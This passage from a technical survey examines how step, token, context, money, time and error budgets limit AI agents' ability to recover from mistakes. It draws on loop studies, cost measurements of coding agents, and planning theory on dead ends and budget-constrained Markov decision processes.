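One household run shows how much slack a loop can use up. Jev had to put a cool tomato in the microwave, but put in one it hadn't cooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. At step 27 the language model took over, opened the door and took out the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Finishing took eight steps, and 74 remained when the language model took over, so the run had at least 66 steps of slack. Without help, Jev looped until it reached the 100-step limit. If the loop never took it further from the goal, the task was still solvable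 after step 92, with eight steps left.

Removing loops doesn't always lead to success. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the action that repeated the loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57% to 6%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to under five. But the success rate barely rose, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the model evidently couldn't use the freed steps to complete many more tasks. The same kind of training did help the larger Qwen3-32B, whose success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

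They also tried a simple block that refused any repeated call and returned its earlier result. Qwen3-8B's success rate stayed at about 25%, and it used almost as many steps as before. Jev's harness had replaced the repeated action with a different one, but this block gave the model no new information and left it just as likely to repeat itself. Extra slack helps an agent only if it can find a better action to take.

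Detecting a loop also uses up slack, because the harness has to see some repetition first. Yu and colleagues allow an action twice before they intervene. Kadu and Krishnan wait for five low progress scores, which takes at least five unproductive steps if each step gets at most one score. A quicker trigger would save slack but would also interrupt agents that repeat an action for good reason, such as to check whether a download has finished.

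### When several affordable mistakes add up

In the earlier example, the agent has a 20-step budget for a ten-step task, which leaves ten steps of slack. If each separate mistake uses three of these (one wrong step, one step to notice it and one to undo it), three mistakes use nine and leave one. A fourth brings the total to twelve, so the run would need 22 steps. The wrong step that begins the fourth mistake is the first fatal step, but only because of its position, since avoiding any one of the four mistakes would have saved the run.

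This arithmetic may help explain why many of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues traced had no single step that accounted for most of the loss. There is less direct evidence. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, which averaged 27 steps. They found 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run. Earlier researchers had marked one error in each run as critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, or about four per run. The annotators had low agreement on what became of each error. The counts don't include the steps that each repair took, so they can't show how often the repairs together used up a budget.

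When Qi and colleagues look for the cause of a failure, they consider how much of the run it takes to repair an error. They label an error "budget debt" if the agent takes more than half of the run to resolve it, since they reason that too little of the run is usually left by then. In the airline case, they gave this label to an early miscalculation of a fee. They didn't blame it for the failure, because the agent would have offered the impossible upgrade anyway.

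The rule has two weaknesses as a measure of lost slack. It compares the delay with the length of the run, not with the cap, so an error can count as budget debt in a run that ended with most of its budget unused. It also treats each error separately. If an agent makes three errors one after another and each takes a quarter of the run to resolve, none counts as budget debt, although together they leave only a quarter of the run for the task.

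## How do limits on steps, tokens, context, money and time differ?

Most runs have several caps, and one mistake can use a little of one budget and nearly all of another. If an agent rents the wrong cloud machines for a thousand dollars, it uses one step and very few tokens. Its slack in steps would barely change, but it might not have enough money left to finish the project.

### Internal and external budgets

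*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict how much more of their budget they will need, divides budgets into internal and external ones. An internal budget covers the model's own computation, counted in tokens. An external budget covers the resources that the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, time and stock.

In one warehouse simulation, an agent manages a manufacturer's stock and finances for 24 weeks. A run counts as feasible if it reaches a target amount of cash within caps on total spending, weeks and storage. Keeping one item for one week uses one item-week of storage. If the agent orders 100 items too many in week 2 and never sells them, they use 2,200 item-weeks by week 24, whereas the same mistake in week 22 would use only 200. The agent can draw supplier credit when cash runs short, but must repay it later.

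The amount of computation a model uses need not rise with the effects of its actions. A model can reason for 10,000 tokens without changing anything, or use 50 to place a ruinous order. Money is harder to classify because a budget can cover both the model's tokens and its purchases. The table therefore lists each budget separately.

| Budget | What uses it up | Can the agent get any back? | Most expensive kind of mistake |
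|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Every round, equally | No | Many small actions that achieve nothing |
| Total tokens | All reading and writing, including rereading | No | A detour in a run with a long history |
| Context window | Text kept in the history | Yes, by compaction | Filling it with useless text, then losing useful facts |
| Money | Model calls and purchases | Sometimes, through a refund | A purchase nobody can reverse, or an unattended loop |
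| Clock time | Model calls, tools and waiting | No | One slow or hanging command |
| Failed calls | Every action that returns an error | No | Repeating a call that can't work |

A person can raise most of these caps during a run, but the agent usually can't.

### Steps and tokens

A step budget falls by one each round, whether the agent reads one line or runs a thousand tests. An agent can therefore save steps by doing more in each. The exe.dev blog post *expensively quadratic*, on the cost of coding agents, criticizes harnesses that don't return a long file in one piece. The agent will read the whole file anyway, so it may as well use one call instead of five.

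Tokens are harder to budget because later steps use more of them. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so many harnesses send it the whole history each time. If each step adds p tokens, the model reads p tokens at step 1, 2p at step 2, and so on. Over n steps this comes to:

> total tokens read = p × n(n + 1) / 2

The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The next table assumes 2,000 new tokens per step.

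| Steps taken | Tokens read so far | Tokens read in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 420,000 | 310,000 |
| 30 | 930,000 | 510,000 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | 710,000 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | 910,000 |
| 60 | 3,660,000 | 1,110,000 |

In a 50-step run, the model processes about half of its input tokens after step 35, and extending the run by ten steps uses ten times as many tokens as the first ten steps did. Fixed instructions add the same number of tokens to every step, and *Green SARC* (2026) accounts for them in its version of this calculation.

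The invoice agent's repair takes twelve steps whenever the agent starts it, but it uses about 636,000 tokens if the agent starts after step 20 and 1.14 million if it starts after step 41. A later repair therefore uses more of a token budget, even if the damage to the files hasn't grown.

An early detour can add as many tokens as a late one. Suppose a 40-step task takes 50 steps because ten are wasted. The waste adds 910,000 tokens wherever it occurs. If the wasted steps come first, they use only 110,000 tokens themselves, but they leave 20,000 tokens of useless text in the history, which the model rereads at each of the next 40 steps. Restarting with a clean history right after the detour would avoid most of the loss. If the detour comes last, all 910,000 tokens have been used by the time it ends, so restarting can't save them.

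How closely real runs follow the formula depends on the harness. *Green SARC* tested it on 8,902 recorded chat conversations and found no such acceleration. It attributes quadratic growth to systems that resend everything. The coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) do this, and they used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-round chat about code.

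If a harness keeps the history to a fixed size, total token use grows linearly instead. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates that with 500 new tokens per turn, rereading the full history takes about six times as many tokens over 100 turns as keeping the history to 4,000 tokens, and 13 times as many over 200. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) measured a smaller saving. On the longer of two tasks, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments used 1.25 million tokens when it reread its history and 627,000 when it didn't.

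### What caching changes

Prompt caching lets model providers avoid most of the work of rereading. When a request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider reuses its stored calculations for that text and charges less for it. This lowers the price of those tokens but not the number of tokens the model reads.

exe.dev gives Anthropic's prices for the model Claude Opus 4.5 as $5 per million ordinary input tokens, $6.25 to store new text in the cache, and $0.50 to read it back. Of the 2.55 million tokens in the 50-step example, only 100,000 are new. Reading them all at the ordinary price would come to $12.75, and with caching it comes to about $1.85. But a cap of two million total tokens would stop the run at step 45 in either case.

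*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) found a similar ratio in 600 published runs of coding agents. If caching worked almost perfectly, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache, and ignoring caching would overstate the cost about sevenfold. Rereading can still make up most of the bill. In one ordinary programming session that exe.dev examined, cached reads accounted for 87% of the $12.93 total.

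Even with caching, the number of steps matters more to the price than the length of each tool's output. In Kumar and Pandey's data, the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), and average output size explained 4%. Some correlation between steps and cost is unavoidable, because a run's cost is the sum of its steps' costs. Runs with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much, less than the fourfold increase that the simple formula approaches. But the dataset excludes every run that reached its step limit, so it provides little evidence about runs that exhausted a budget.

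"Token budget" can also refer to different quantities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), counts all input, output and reasoning tokens towards its caps. Lin and colleagues count only the fresh tokens at each turn. By their count, the 50-step example uses 100,000 tokens rather than 2.55 million, and a late step uses no more than an early one. Whether a repair fits the budget therefore depends on which count the harness uses.

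### The context window

The context window limits how much text the agent can hold at once rather than how much it can use in total, so the agent can clear space and continue. McFadyen and colleagues do this by compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older part of its history. Their harness starts compaction once the history exceeds 130,000 tokens, which takes about 65 steps at 2,000 tokens per step.

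Compaction frees space in the context window but doesn't restore any of the total token budget. It does make later steps use fewer tokens, because the model then reads a summary instead of the full history. But the summary may omit something the agent needs for a repair. To undo an edit, an agent may need the original line, the name of the file, or the fact that it made the edit at all. Even one missing entry can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues found that models often repeat an action once its record disappears.

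In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents respond to missing text. They ran two agents on 100 real software bugs, for 9,400 runs in all, and randomly deleted parts of the history without summarizing them, which is harsher than compaction. When the harness kept the latest two steps intact, the number of bugs fixed did not fall significantly in 37 of 42 comparisons. Deleting old reasoning did little harm, but deleting old tool output, such as file contents, made the agents fetch the same material again.

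The agents mostly fetched what they had lost. They reread deleted file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as contents that the harness had kept. Even with a full history, one agent typically went back to a file after twelve steps and the other after six, so protecting only the last two steps leaves out much of what they will need. An agent can recover a lost fact by fetching it again only if the fact still exists outside the history. For example, it can't recover a line it has overwritten in a file unless someone kept a copy.

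Partial deletion can also lead an agent to try to repair damage that doesn't exist. In another test, the harness removed random words from tool output before the agent saw it. One agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damage to the project's files and tried to fix the files.

### Money

An agent spends money on model calls and on anything else it buys or rents. When something goes wrong, model calls usually use up the budget gradually, but a purchase can use it up in one step.

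Suppose an agent has $500 to replace a broken part and orders the wrong one for $300. The right part also costs $300. If the shop gives no refunds, the task is lost after one action, however many steps and tokens remain. If the shop refunds the money in five days, the agent can order again, but it can't recover the time it spent waiting, and the new part may arrive too late.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of gradual overspending that users reported in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan groups the incidents by cause, along with 47 related reports, such as requests for a spending cap that the software lacked. The largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports, is retry loops, in which the software keeps repeating a failing operation. Another 22 reports concern software that didn't correctly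 show what a run was costing. A second rater agreed only moderately with the grouping, so the exact group sizes are unreliable. Because Khan searched for reports of overspending, the catalogue can show that the problem recurs in unrelated projects but not how often it happens.

A cap on the number of model calls doesn't reliably limit the bill, though some operators expect it to. Khan tested such caps on a retry loop with a spending limit of about half a cent. In the worst case, the cost exceeded the limit more than tenfold because the caps didn't control the length of each call.

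Even a dollar cap may not hold exactly. If the software checks the bill after each call, the last call can exceed the limit. Khan's software instead sets aside an upper estimate of the cost before each call and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. By default, it sets aside four to six times the actual cost. With 15 cents left, it would refuse a five-cent call, so it can block a repair that the remaining money would cover.

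### Clock time

A time budget runs down while the model writes, while tools run, and while the agent waits for a person or a server. A test suite that takes 20 minutes uses one step and perhaps a few hundred tokens, but a third of a one-hour budget. Running it after every one-line edit is sensible if only steps are limited, but under a time budget the agent may run out of time before it finishes the task.

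An agent can lose time through no mistake of its own when the provider's servers are slow. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any model call that reached 90 minutes and reran the affected runs, so that such delays wouldn't count against the model. When an agent is working to a customer's deadline, these delays still use up the time it has left.

Waiting can also cost money, because caches expire. According to exe.dev, some sessions had to store their history again after waiting too long for the user. At the prices above, reading a history of 100,000 tokens from the cache costs five cents, while storing it again costs about 63 cents. A tool that runs for longer than the cache lasts would have the same effect.

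Parallel work can save time, but it doesn't save money. If an agent can test three backups on separate machines, and each test takes ten minutes, it finishes in ten minutes instead of thirty. The machines may cost extra.

By contrast, when several complete attempts run side by side, each needs its own tokens. In the earlier example, 2.55 million tokens cover either one run of 50 steps or 23 runs of ten steps, but none of the short runs can complete a twelve-step repair. McFadyen and colleagues compared such divisions of a fixed total. Separate attempts helped most on medical questions and on expert-level questions from many fields, all of which the models answered without tools. They helped least on tasks such as programming, in which an agent builds on its earlier changes.

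Agents that work in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. Two of them may check the balance at the same moment, both find enough money, and both spend it. When Khan reproduced this error, the agents exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, but they never exceeded it when a lock made them take turns.

### Caps on errors

Some harnesses also limit how many times an agent's actions may fail. τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers, ends a run after ten failed tool calls. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this cap in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* using compressed models, which store their internal numbers in fewer bits to save memory.

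In one run, a compressed version of the model Gemma-4-31B tried to check a customer's SIM card with a tool that only the customer could operate. The harness returned an error stating that the tool didn't exist. The agent could have asked the customer to run the check in one message, but it sent the identical call nine more times. The tenth error ended the run with most of its 300 steps unused.

In another run, errors used up the budget even though the agent was making progress. The agent correctly worked out that a customer's phone was on a slow network and had the customer change the setting. But it had already made four calls to a tool it didn't have, and it then made six calls to another missing tool, which brought it to the error cap and ended the run. Jang and colleagues conclude that the error budget, not the agent's reasoning, caused the failure. That may be too generous to the agent,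 since picture messages still weren't working, and in a successful run on the same task the agent had also switched on roaming. The run ended too early to show whether the agent would have found this second fix.

On the telecom tasks, compression raised the average number of failed calls per run from 1.45 to 3.64, and the number of runs that ended at the cap of ten errors from 5 to 46 out of 456. The success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because most runs still had enough room to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the cap had been two, the gap in success rate grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. Compression can therefore have little effect on an agent's success rate under a generous error cap but lower it sharply under a strict one.

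A simple change to the harness removed most of these errors. It checked each call before running it and, if the call was invalid, prompted the model to correct it, up to three times. None of the compressed model's runs then reached the error cap, and its success rate rose to 71.3%. The corrections reduce errors but use tokens on extra model calls.

An error cap doesn't catch mistakes that produce no error. The invoice agent's edits to the wrong file would all count as successful, because the harness carried them out as asked. Conversely, an agent that deliberately tries a few commands to see which work may reach the cap while learning what it needs.

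### A repair has to fit every budget at once

Lin and colleagues write the external budgets as a list of caps, and a run has to stay within all of them. When only one repair is possible, the agent can finish only if that repair fits the tightest budget. Extra money helps an agent that is short of time only if it can use the money to work faster.

When there are several possible repairs, checking each budget separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has ten steps and 20 minutes left. It can inspect the suspect files one at a time, which takes 14 steps and seven minutes, or run a full set of tests to find the fault, which takes four steps and 30 minutes. Each budget looks sufficient when checked alone, because the tests would leave six steps to spare and inspecting the files would leave 13 minutes. But the tests take too long and the inspection takes too many steps, so the run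 is already at a dead end.

The tightest budget can be one that nobody is monitoring. Suppose an agent has 50 steps and two million total tokens, adds 2,000 tokens to its context per step, and rereads the whole context each time. If it discovers a mistake after step 30, a 15-step repair fits in the remaining 20 steps. But the model has already read 930,000 tokens, and the repair would need another 1.14 million, about 70,000 more than it has left. Raising the step cap would not help this run, and raising the token cap might only let it continue until it reaches the next limit.

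Compaction could save the run by reducing the tokens needed for the repair. If the harness replaces the 60,000 tokens of history with a 5,000-token summary, the repair needs about 315,000 tokens, plus about 65,000 to produce the summary. The step limit leaves room for five extra steps. If the summary omits six facts and the agent needs one step to look up each, the repair takes 21 steps and exceeds the step limit, even though compaction has saved tokens.

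When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all of one agent's tool output older than two steps, the agent fixed 70 of 100 bugs, compared with an average of 74.6 when it kept everything. That difference could be due to chance. But the agent's typical run became 73% longer, and 29 runs reached the cap of 200 steps. A tighter step cap would probably have turned some successes into failures.

The shorter histories didn't reliably save money either. Deletion would have reduced the estimated cost in 26 of 42 comparisons if every input token had the same price, but in none with a realistic discount for caching, because changing an early part of the history forces the provider to process everything after it again at full price. Compaction makes such changes less often, so it may cost less than deletion. But in one of Khan's incidents, a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lost $235 in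 four days to a loop of repeated compaction.

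## What does planning theory say about dead ends created by a budget?

A planner is a program that takes a complete model of a problem (its states, its actions and their costs, and the probability of each outcome) and computes a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The model also lets us calculate a state's goal probability, the highest chance of reaching the goal from that state under any policy. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state whose goal probability is zero.

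The definition covers all policies, so a state isn't a dead end just because one agent always fails from it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) calls a state a dead end *for a policy* if that policy never reaches the goal from it. The misleading Matplotlib search may have led Shen and colleagues' agent into a dead end of this kind, but another agent might still have found the bug from there.

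### Putting a price on failure

In the standard model of planning under uncertainty, the stochastic shortest path problem, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. The model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so if no policy is certain to avoid dead ends, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't rank them.

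One remedy is to assign a finite penalty, D, to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. An ordinary flight is much cheaper, but the traveler may miss the connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the better choice.

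Charging the penalty only in dead ends leads to a paradox. Take a state with a single action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the action costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost of this state is:

> ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With a penalty of 100 and a 1% chance of success, this comes to 100.01. That is more than the 100 assigned to a dead end, so the planner ranks the dead end above a state with a 1% chance of success. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction works for any penalty D.

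Kolobov and colleagues fix the model by letting the agent give up in any state, which ends the run with a penalty of D. The cost of a state is then the smaller of D and the expected cost of continuing, so no state can cost more than a dead end. The agent gives up once the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. Because the agent can always end the run by giving up, the standard algorithms work again.

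When the penalty is low, actions with very different goal probabilities can still have the same expected cost. In another of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a second costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3. With any higher penalty, the safe action has the lower expected cost. They prove that for every problem of this kind, a high enough penalty makes the planner maximize goal probability first and minimize cost second. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but 500 was enough on all their test problems. Solving the problems this way was also at least ten times faster than maximizing goal probability directly.

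### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A penalty puts a price on failure but doesn't cap what the agent may spend. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study such a cap under the name limited-budget planning. A task consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state, a goal and a budget. Each action has one or more possible outcomes, and each outcome has a probability, a cost, and a list of the facts it changes. A state records the remaining budget as well as the facts, and four rules govern it:

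- When an outcome occurs, its cost comes off the remaining budget.
- The agent can take an action if its preconditions hold and the cost of at least one outcome fits the remaining budget.
- The agent succeeds if the goal facts are true and the remaining budget is zero or more.
- A state with a negative remaining budget is lost, even if the goal facts are true in it.

The second rule allows gambles. An agent with five minutes left may start a set of tests that takes three minutes on a fast machine and ten on a slow one. The run continues with two minutes left if the agent gets the fast machine, but is lost if it gets the slow one.

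The goal probability V follows from these rules. It is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a lost state. In any other state s, it comes from the best available action:

> V(s) = the maximum, over available actions, of the sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × V of the state it leads to)

The invoice program's files with thirty steps left and the same files with nine left are therefore two different states, each with its own V. Ishmam and Marino's flag is the special case in which outcomes are certain and every action uses one step. The model also extends to several budgets, where each state includes the amount left in every budget.

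Recording the remaining budget has a further advantage if every outcome uses some of the budget. Suppose two web pages, neither of them the goal, link only to each other. Without a budget, the value of each page equals the value of the other, so the equations hold whether both values are 0, 0.4 or 1. A planner that starts with an optimistic guess of 1 would never correct it. With a budget, the first page with nine steps left leads to the second with eight, which leads to the first with seven. The agent never returns to the same state, even when it returns to the same page, because it has fewer steps left. The planner can therefore start from the states with no budget left and work upwards, calculating each value once.

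Cycles become possible again when actions use none of the budget or when the agent can refill its resources. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies refillable resources. One example, based on the Mars 2020 mission, is a helicopter that recharges its batteries at a rover. A context window that the harness can compact resembles those batteries.

### A repair that may take several attempts

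Consider a repair that works with probability 0.3 and takes four steps per attempt, including the step that shows whether it worked. A failed attempt changes nothing except the budget, and the attempts are independent. With fewer than four steps left, the goal probability is zero. With n ≥ 4 steps left, it is:

> V(n) = 0.3 + 0.7 × V(n − 4)

The first term is the chance that the next attempt works. The second is the chance that it fails, multiplied by the goal probability with four fewer steps. This gives V(4) = 0.30, then V(8) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51, then V(12) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.66. If enough steps remain for k attempts, the goal probability is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

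| Steps remaining | Attempts that fit | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 12–15 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 16–19 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 20–23 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 24–27 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 28–31 | 7 | 0.92 |

The run reaches a dead end only when fewer than four steps remain, but by then it may have already lost much of its chance of reaching the goal. The harm from a wasted step depends on when it happens. Going from 15 remaining steps to 14 doesn't change the goal probability, while going from 12 to 11 removes a whole attempt and lowers it by 15 percentage points.

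A penalty for failure would lead to different behavior than a budget. The repair takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average, or about 13.3 steps. If the penalty equals 20 steps, the agent keeps trying however often it fails, because the expected number of steps remaining is always about 13.3. If the penalty equals ten steps, it gives up before the first attempt. With a budget of 12 steps and no penalty, it makes up to three attempts. With a penalty, the agent's decision depends only on what lies ahead, whereas a budget makes the steps already used matter too.

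### Proving that a run is lost

A planner often faces too many states to calculate every value. Steinmetz and colleagues reduce the work by discarding states that they can prove are dead ends. They first simplify the problem so that the agent chooses the outcome of each action, as if it were always lucky. They then estimate the cheapest route to the goal in this easier problem, using a method that never overestimates. If the estimate h(s) is greater than the remaining budget b(s), the state is a dead end:

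> if h(s) > b(s), then V(s) = 0

Any lucky route uses at least h(s) of the budget, which is more than the agent has left. The real agent can't do better than an agent that always gets the outcome it wants, so no sequence of outcomes reaches the goal within the remaining budget. In the example above, the shortest lucky route is one successful attempt, which takes four steps, so the test proves that a run with three steps left can't reach the goal.

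A state that passes the test may still be a dead end, because the estimate may be too low. For the invoice agent, a simple estimate might count four actions the repair requires: restoring the old copy, opening the right file, editing it and running the tests. At step 41 the agent has nine steps left, so the state passes, even though we assumed the full repair takes twelve. An estimate of zero also never overestimates, but with it every state still within the budget passes.

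The test can justify stopping a run but not continuing one. Even if the estimate exactly equals the smallest budget that could suffice with luck, passing shows only that the chance of success isn't zero. For example, a four-step repair that works once in a million attempts passes with four steps left.

Better estimates find more dead ends. Steinmetz and colleagues gave each planner 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory per problem. On 60 problems about planetary rovers with limited energy, one of their search methods solved 25 without the test and 46 when the test used an estimate called LM-cut. LM-cut is built from sets of actions, and every plan must use at least one action from each set. On 60 problems with limited fuel, the number solved rose from 12 to 42. The method solved all 90 problems from a driving domain with or without the test.

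A planner can also save work if it only needs to know whether the goal probability reaches a threshold. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability and stops as soon as the lower bound reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it. For a threshold of 50% in the repair example, it can stop after counting two attempts, which already give 51%, even if the budget allows a hundred.

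### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

In a standard constrained Markov decision process, the budget limits only a policy's expected cost. Trying the repair until it works takes 13.3 steps on average, so it satisfies an expected budget of 14 steps even though 34% of runs fail three times and need at least 16. Runs that finish in four steps bring the average down, but an agent in a long run can't use the steps they saved.

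A budget that only has to hold on average can suit an operator who pays for thousands of runs from one account, but it doesn't describe a harness that stops every run at step 50. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows that policies designed for an expected budget can exceed a hard one by an arbitrarily large amount. Designing for a smaller expected budget doesn't solve this, because the resulting policy can perform far worse than the best policy that respects the hard limit.

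*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes an intermediate option, a chance constraint, which limits the probability of overspending. McMahan and Zhu go further and require that the agent never exceed its budget. To meet this requirement without being needlessly cautious, a policy must account for what the agent has spent so far, so they add the running cost to the state, much as Steinmetz and colleagues add the remaining budget. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state for agents that learn by trial and error.

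The two models still differ on gambles. The tests might take ten minutes, so the agent with five minutes left may start them under Steinmetz and colleagues' rules, but not under McMahan and Zhu's. If the harness simply ends the run at the deadline, and doing nothing would fail anyway, the gamble is worth taking. If overspending means an unpaid bill or an empty fuel tank, the stricter rule makes more sense.

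### How large a budget is enough?

Engineers who verify systems with random behavior study a closely related problem called cost-bounded reachability, which is to find the probability of reaching a goal before a resource runs out. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that computes this probability for a given model. The traditional method adds the remaining resource to the state, as in limited-budget planning, so the model grows with the budget. A task with 10,000 situations and a 50-step budget can have up to 510,000 states, one for each combination of a situation and a number of remaining steps from 0 to 50.

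In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) avoid most of this growth. Their simplest method works through the budgets in order, using the values for one budget to calculate those for the next, so it never stores the whole enlarged model. Without extra computation, it also produces the goal probability for every budget up to the cap, which shows how much each additional unit of budget raises that probability, as the table for the repair does.

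In one example from the planning literature, an agent with an unlimited budget is certain to reach the goal by repeating the same action. With a budget of zero, the agent's chance of reaching the goal is 25%, and with a budget of one it is 40%. With larger budgets, the best strategy is to repeat the action until one unit is left and then switch to a different one. An agent that behaves the same way throughout a run may therefore do worse than one that changes its approach near the end.

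The reverse problem is to find the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, call this a quantile query. For the repair, any chance of success requires at least four steps. A 90% chance requires seven attempts, or 28 steps, since six attempts give only 88%. A 99% chance requires 13 attempts, or 52 steps, nearly twice as many. No finite budget makes success certain, because every attempt might fail. When the requirement is either a probability of exactly 1 or just some chance above 0, Ummels and Baier's algorithm runs in polynomial time, which grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size. For specific probabilities between 0 and 1, their algorithm can take exponential time.

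Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, show how to answer these queries by binary search. They first calculate a budget that is certainly large enough, then repeatedly halve the range that contains the smallest sufficient budget. Their formula for the starting budget is very conservative, giving 216 steps for a 90% chance of completing the repair when 28 are enough. The starting budget doesn't have to be close, though, because the search from 216 needs only about eight checks.

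### How hard are these calculations?

Even a small problem can require a strategy that depends on how much the agent has already spent. In Haase and Kiefer's example, the agent has a budget of 5, and its first action costs either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that always costs 3 and a risky one that costs either 1 or 6 with equal probability.

If the first action cost 1, the agent has 4 left and should choose the safe action. If it cost 3, the agent has 2 left and should choose the risky action, which has a 50% chance of success, because the safe one would exceed the budget. This strategy succeeds 75% of the time, while always choosing the same action, safe or risky, succeeds 50% of the time. The safe action has the lower average cost, so a planner that minimizes average cost would always choose it and succeed two-thirds as often as it could.

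Haase and Kiefer study how hard it is to decide whether some strategy reaches the target within budget with a required probability. The difficulty depends on whether the agent has choices and whether it can return to an earlier situation, regardless of how much budget remains.

| Does the agent have choices? | Can it return to earlier situations? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | PP-complete |
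| No | Yes | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as a problem called PosSLP |
| Yes | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Yes | Yes | EXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP is the class solvable in exponential time. PP covers questions about whether a randomized polynomial-time program answers yes at least half the time. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. Every algorithm for an EXP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

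The EXP result applies to budget conditions that can combine several limits, such as a requirement to spend an exact amount. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is as hard with a single upper limit. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) shows that a related problem, deciding whether a given first action is best for reaching a goal within a step limit, is also EXP-complete. But deciding whether the goal can be reached with certainty within the limit takes only polynomial time.

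These results measure difficulty against the length of the problem's description, and a large budget adds little to that length. A budget of two million tokens takes seven digits to write, but a planner that tracks every remaining token may have to consider two million budget levels. Haase and Kiefer note that the running time is polynomial in the budget's numerical value. A 50-step cap is therefore small enough for direct calculation if the number of situations is manageable.

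Planning is harder with several budgets than with one. McMahan and Zhu show that with a single hard budget, finding the best policy is already as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. With two or more, even finding a policy that respects all of them is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. So there is no known fast, general fix for the mistake of checking steps and minutes separately, as in the example with the tests and the suspect files. An exact check may have to consider many combinations of actions, although this is easy when only a few repairs exist.

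### What agents on open-ended tasks lack

All these calculations start from a model that lists the states, the costs and the probabilities. A coding agent working on an unfamiliar project has no such list. It can write any command, and nobody has recorded what each command would do to the files.

The agent also sees only part of the state. Hensel and colleagues note that with partial observation, checking whether the probability of reaching a given state stays below a limit is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. A step cap makes the question decidable if the numbers of actions and observations are finite, because there are then only finitely many possible histories. But a 50-step run with ten possible actions and ten possible results at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories, which is far too many to check.

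The amount of budget an action uses is also uncertain. Limited-budget planning assumes that each outcome uses a fixed amount, but a model call can produce a short answer or a long one, and a tool can hang. Proving a dead end also requires an estimate of the budget needed to finish that is never too high, and for open-ended tasks such estimates are often very weak. In the earlier example of the shop's most-reviewed printer, a lucky guess could finish the task in one step, so no valid estimate can be higher than one step. The test would detect a dead end only once the agent had no steps left.

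The average number of steps that recovery took in past runs is more informative, but it can't prove that an agent has too few steps left to recover. The successful recoveries that Zhao and colleagues studied took a median of five steps. A harness that treated five as the minimum would stop every agent with four steps left, including any that could have recovered in four or fewer.

Probabilities usually come from a limited number of trials. If the repair worked in three of ten tests, 0.3 is the natural estimate, but a true rate of 0.1 or 0.6 is also plausible. For at least a 90% chance of success, the agent needs three attempts (12 steps) if the true rate is 0.6, but 22 attempts (88 steps) if it is 0.1. The recommended budget varies by a factor of about seven, even though the calculation is exact.

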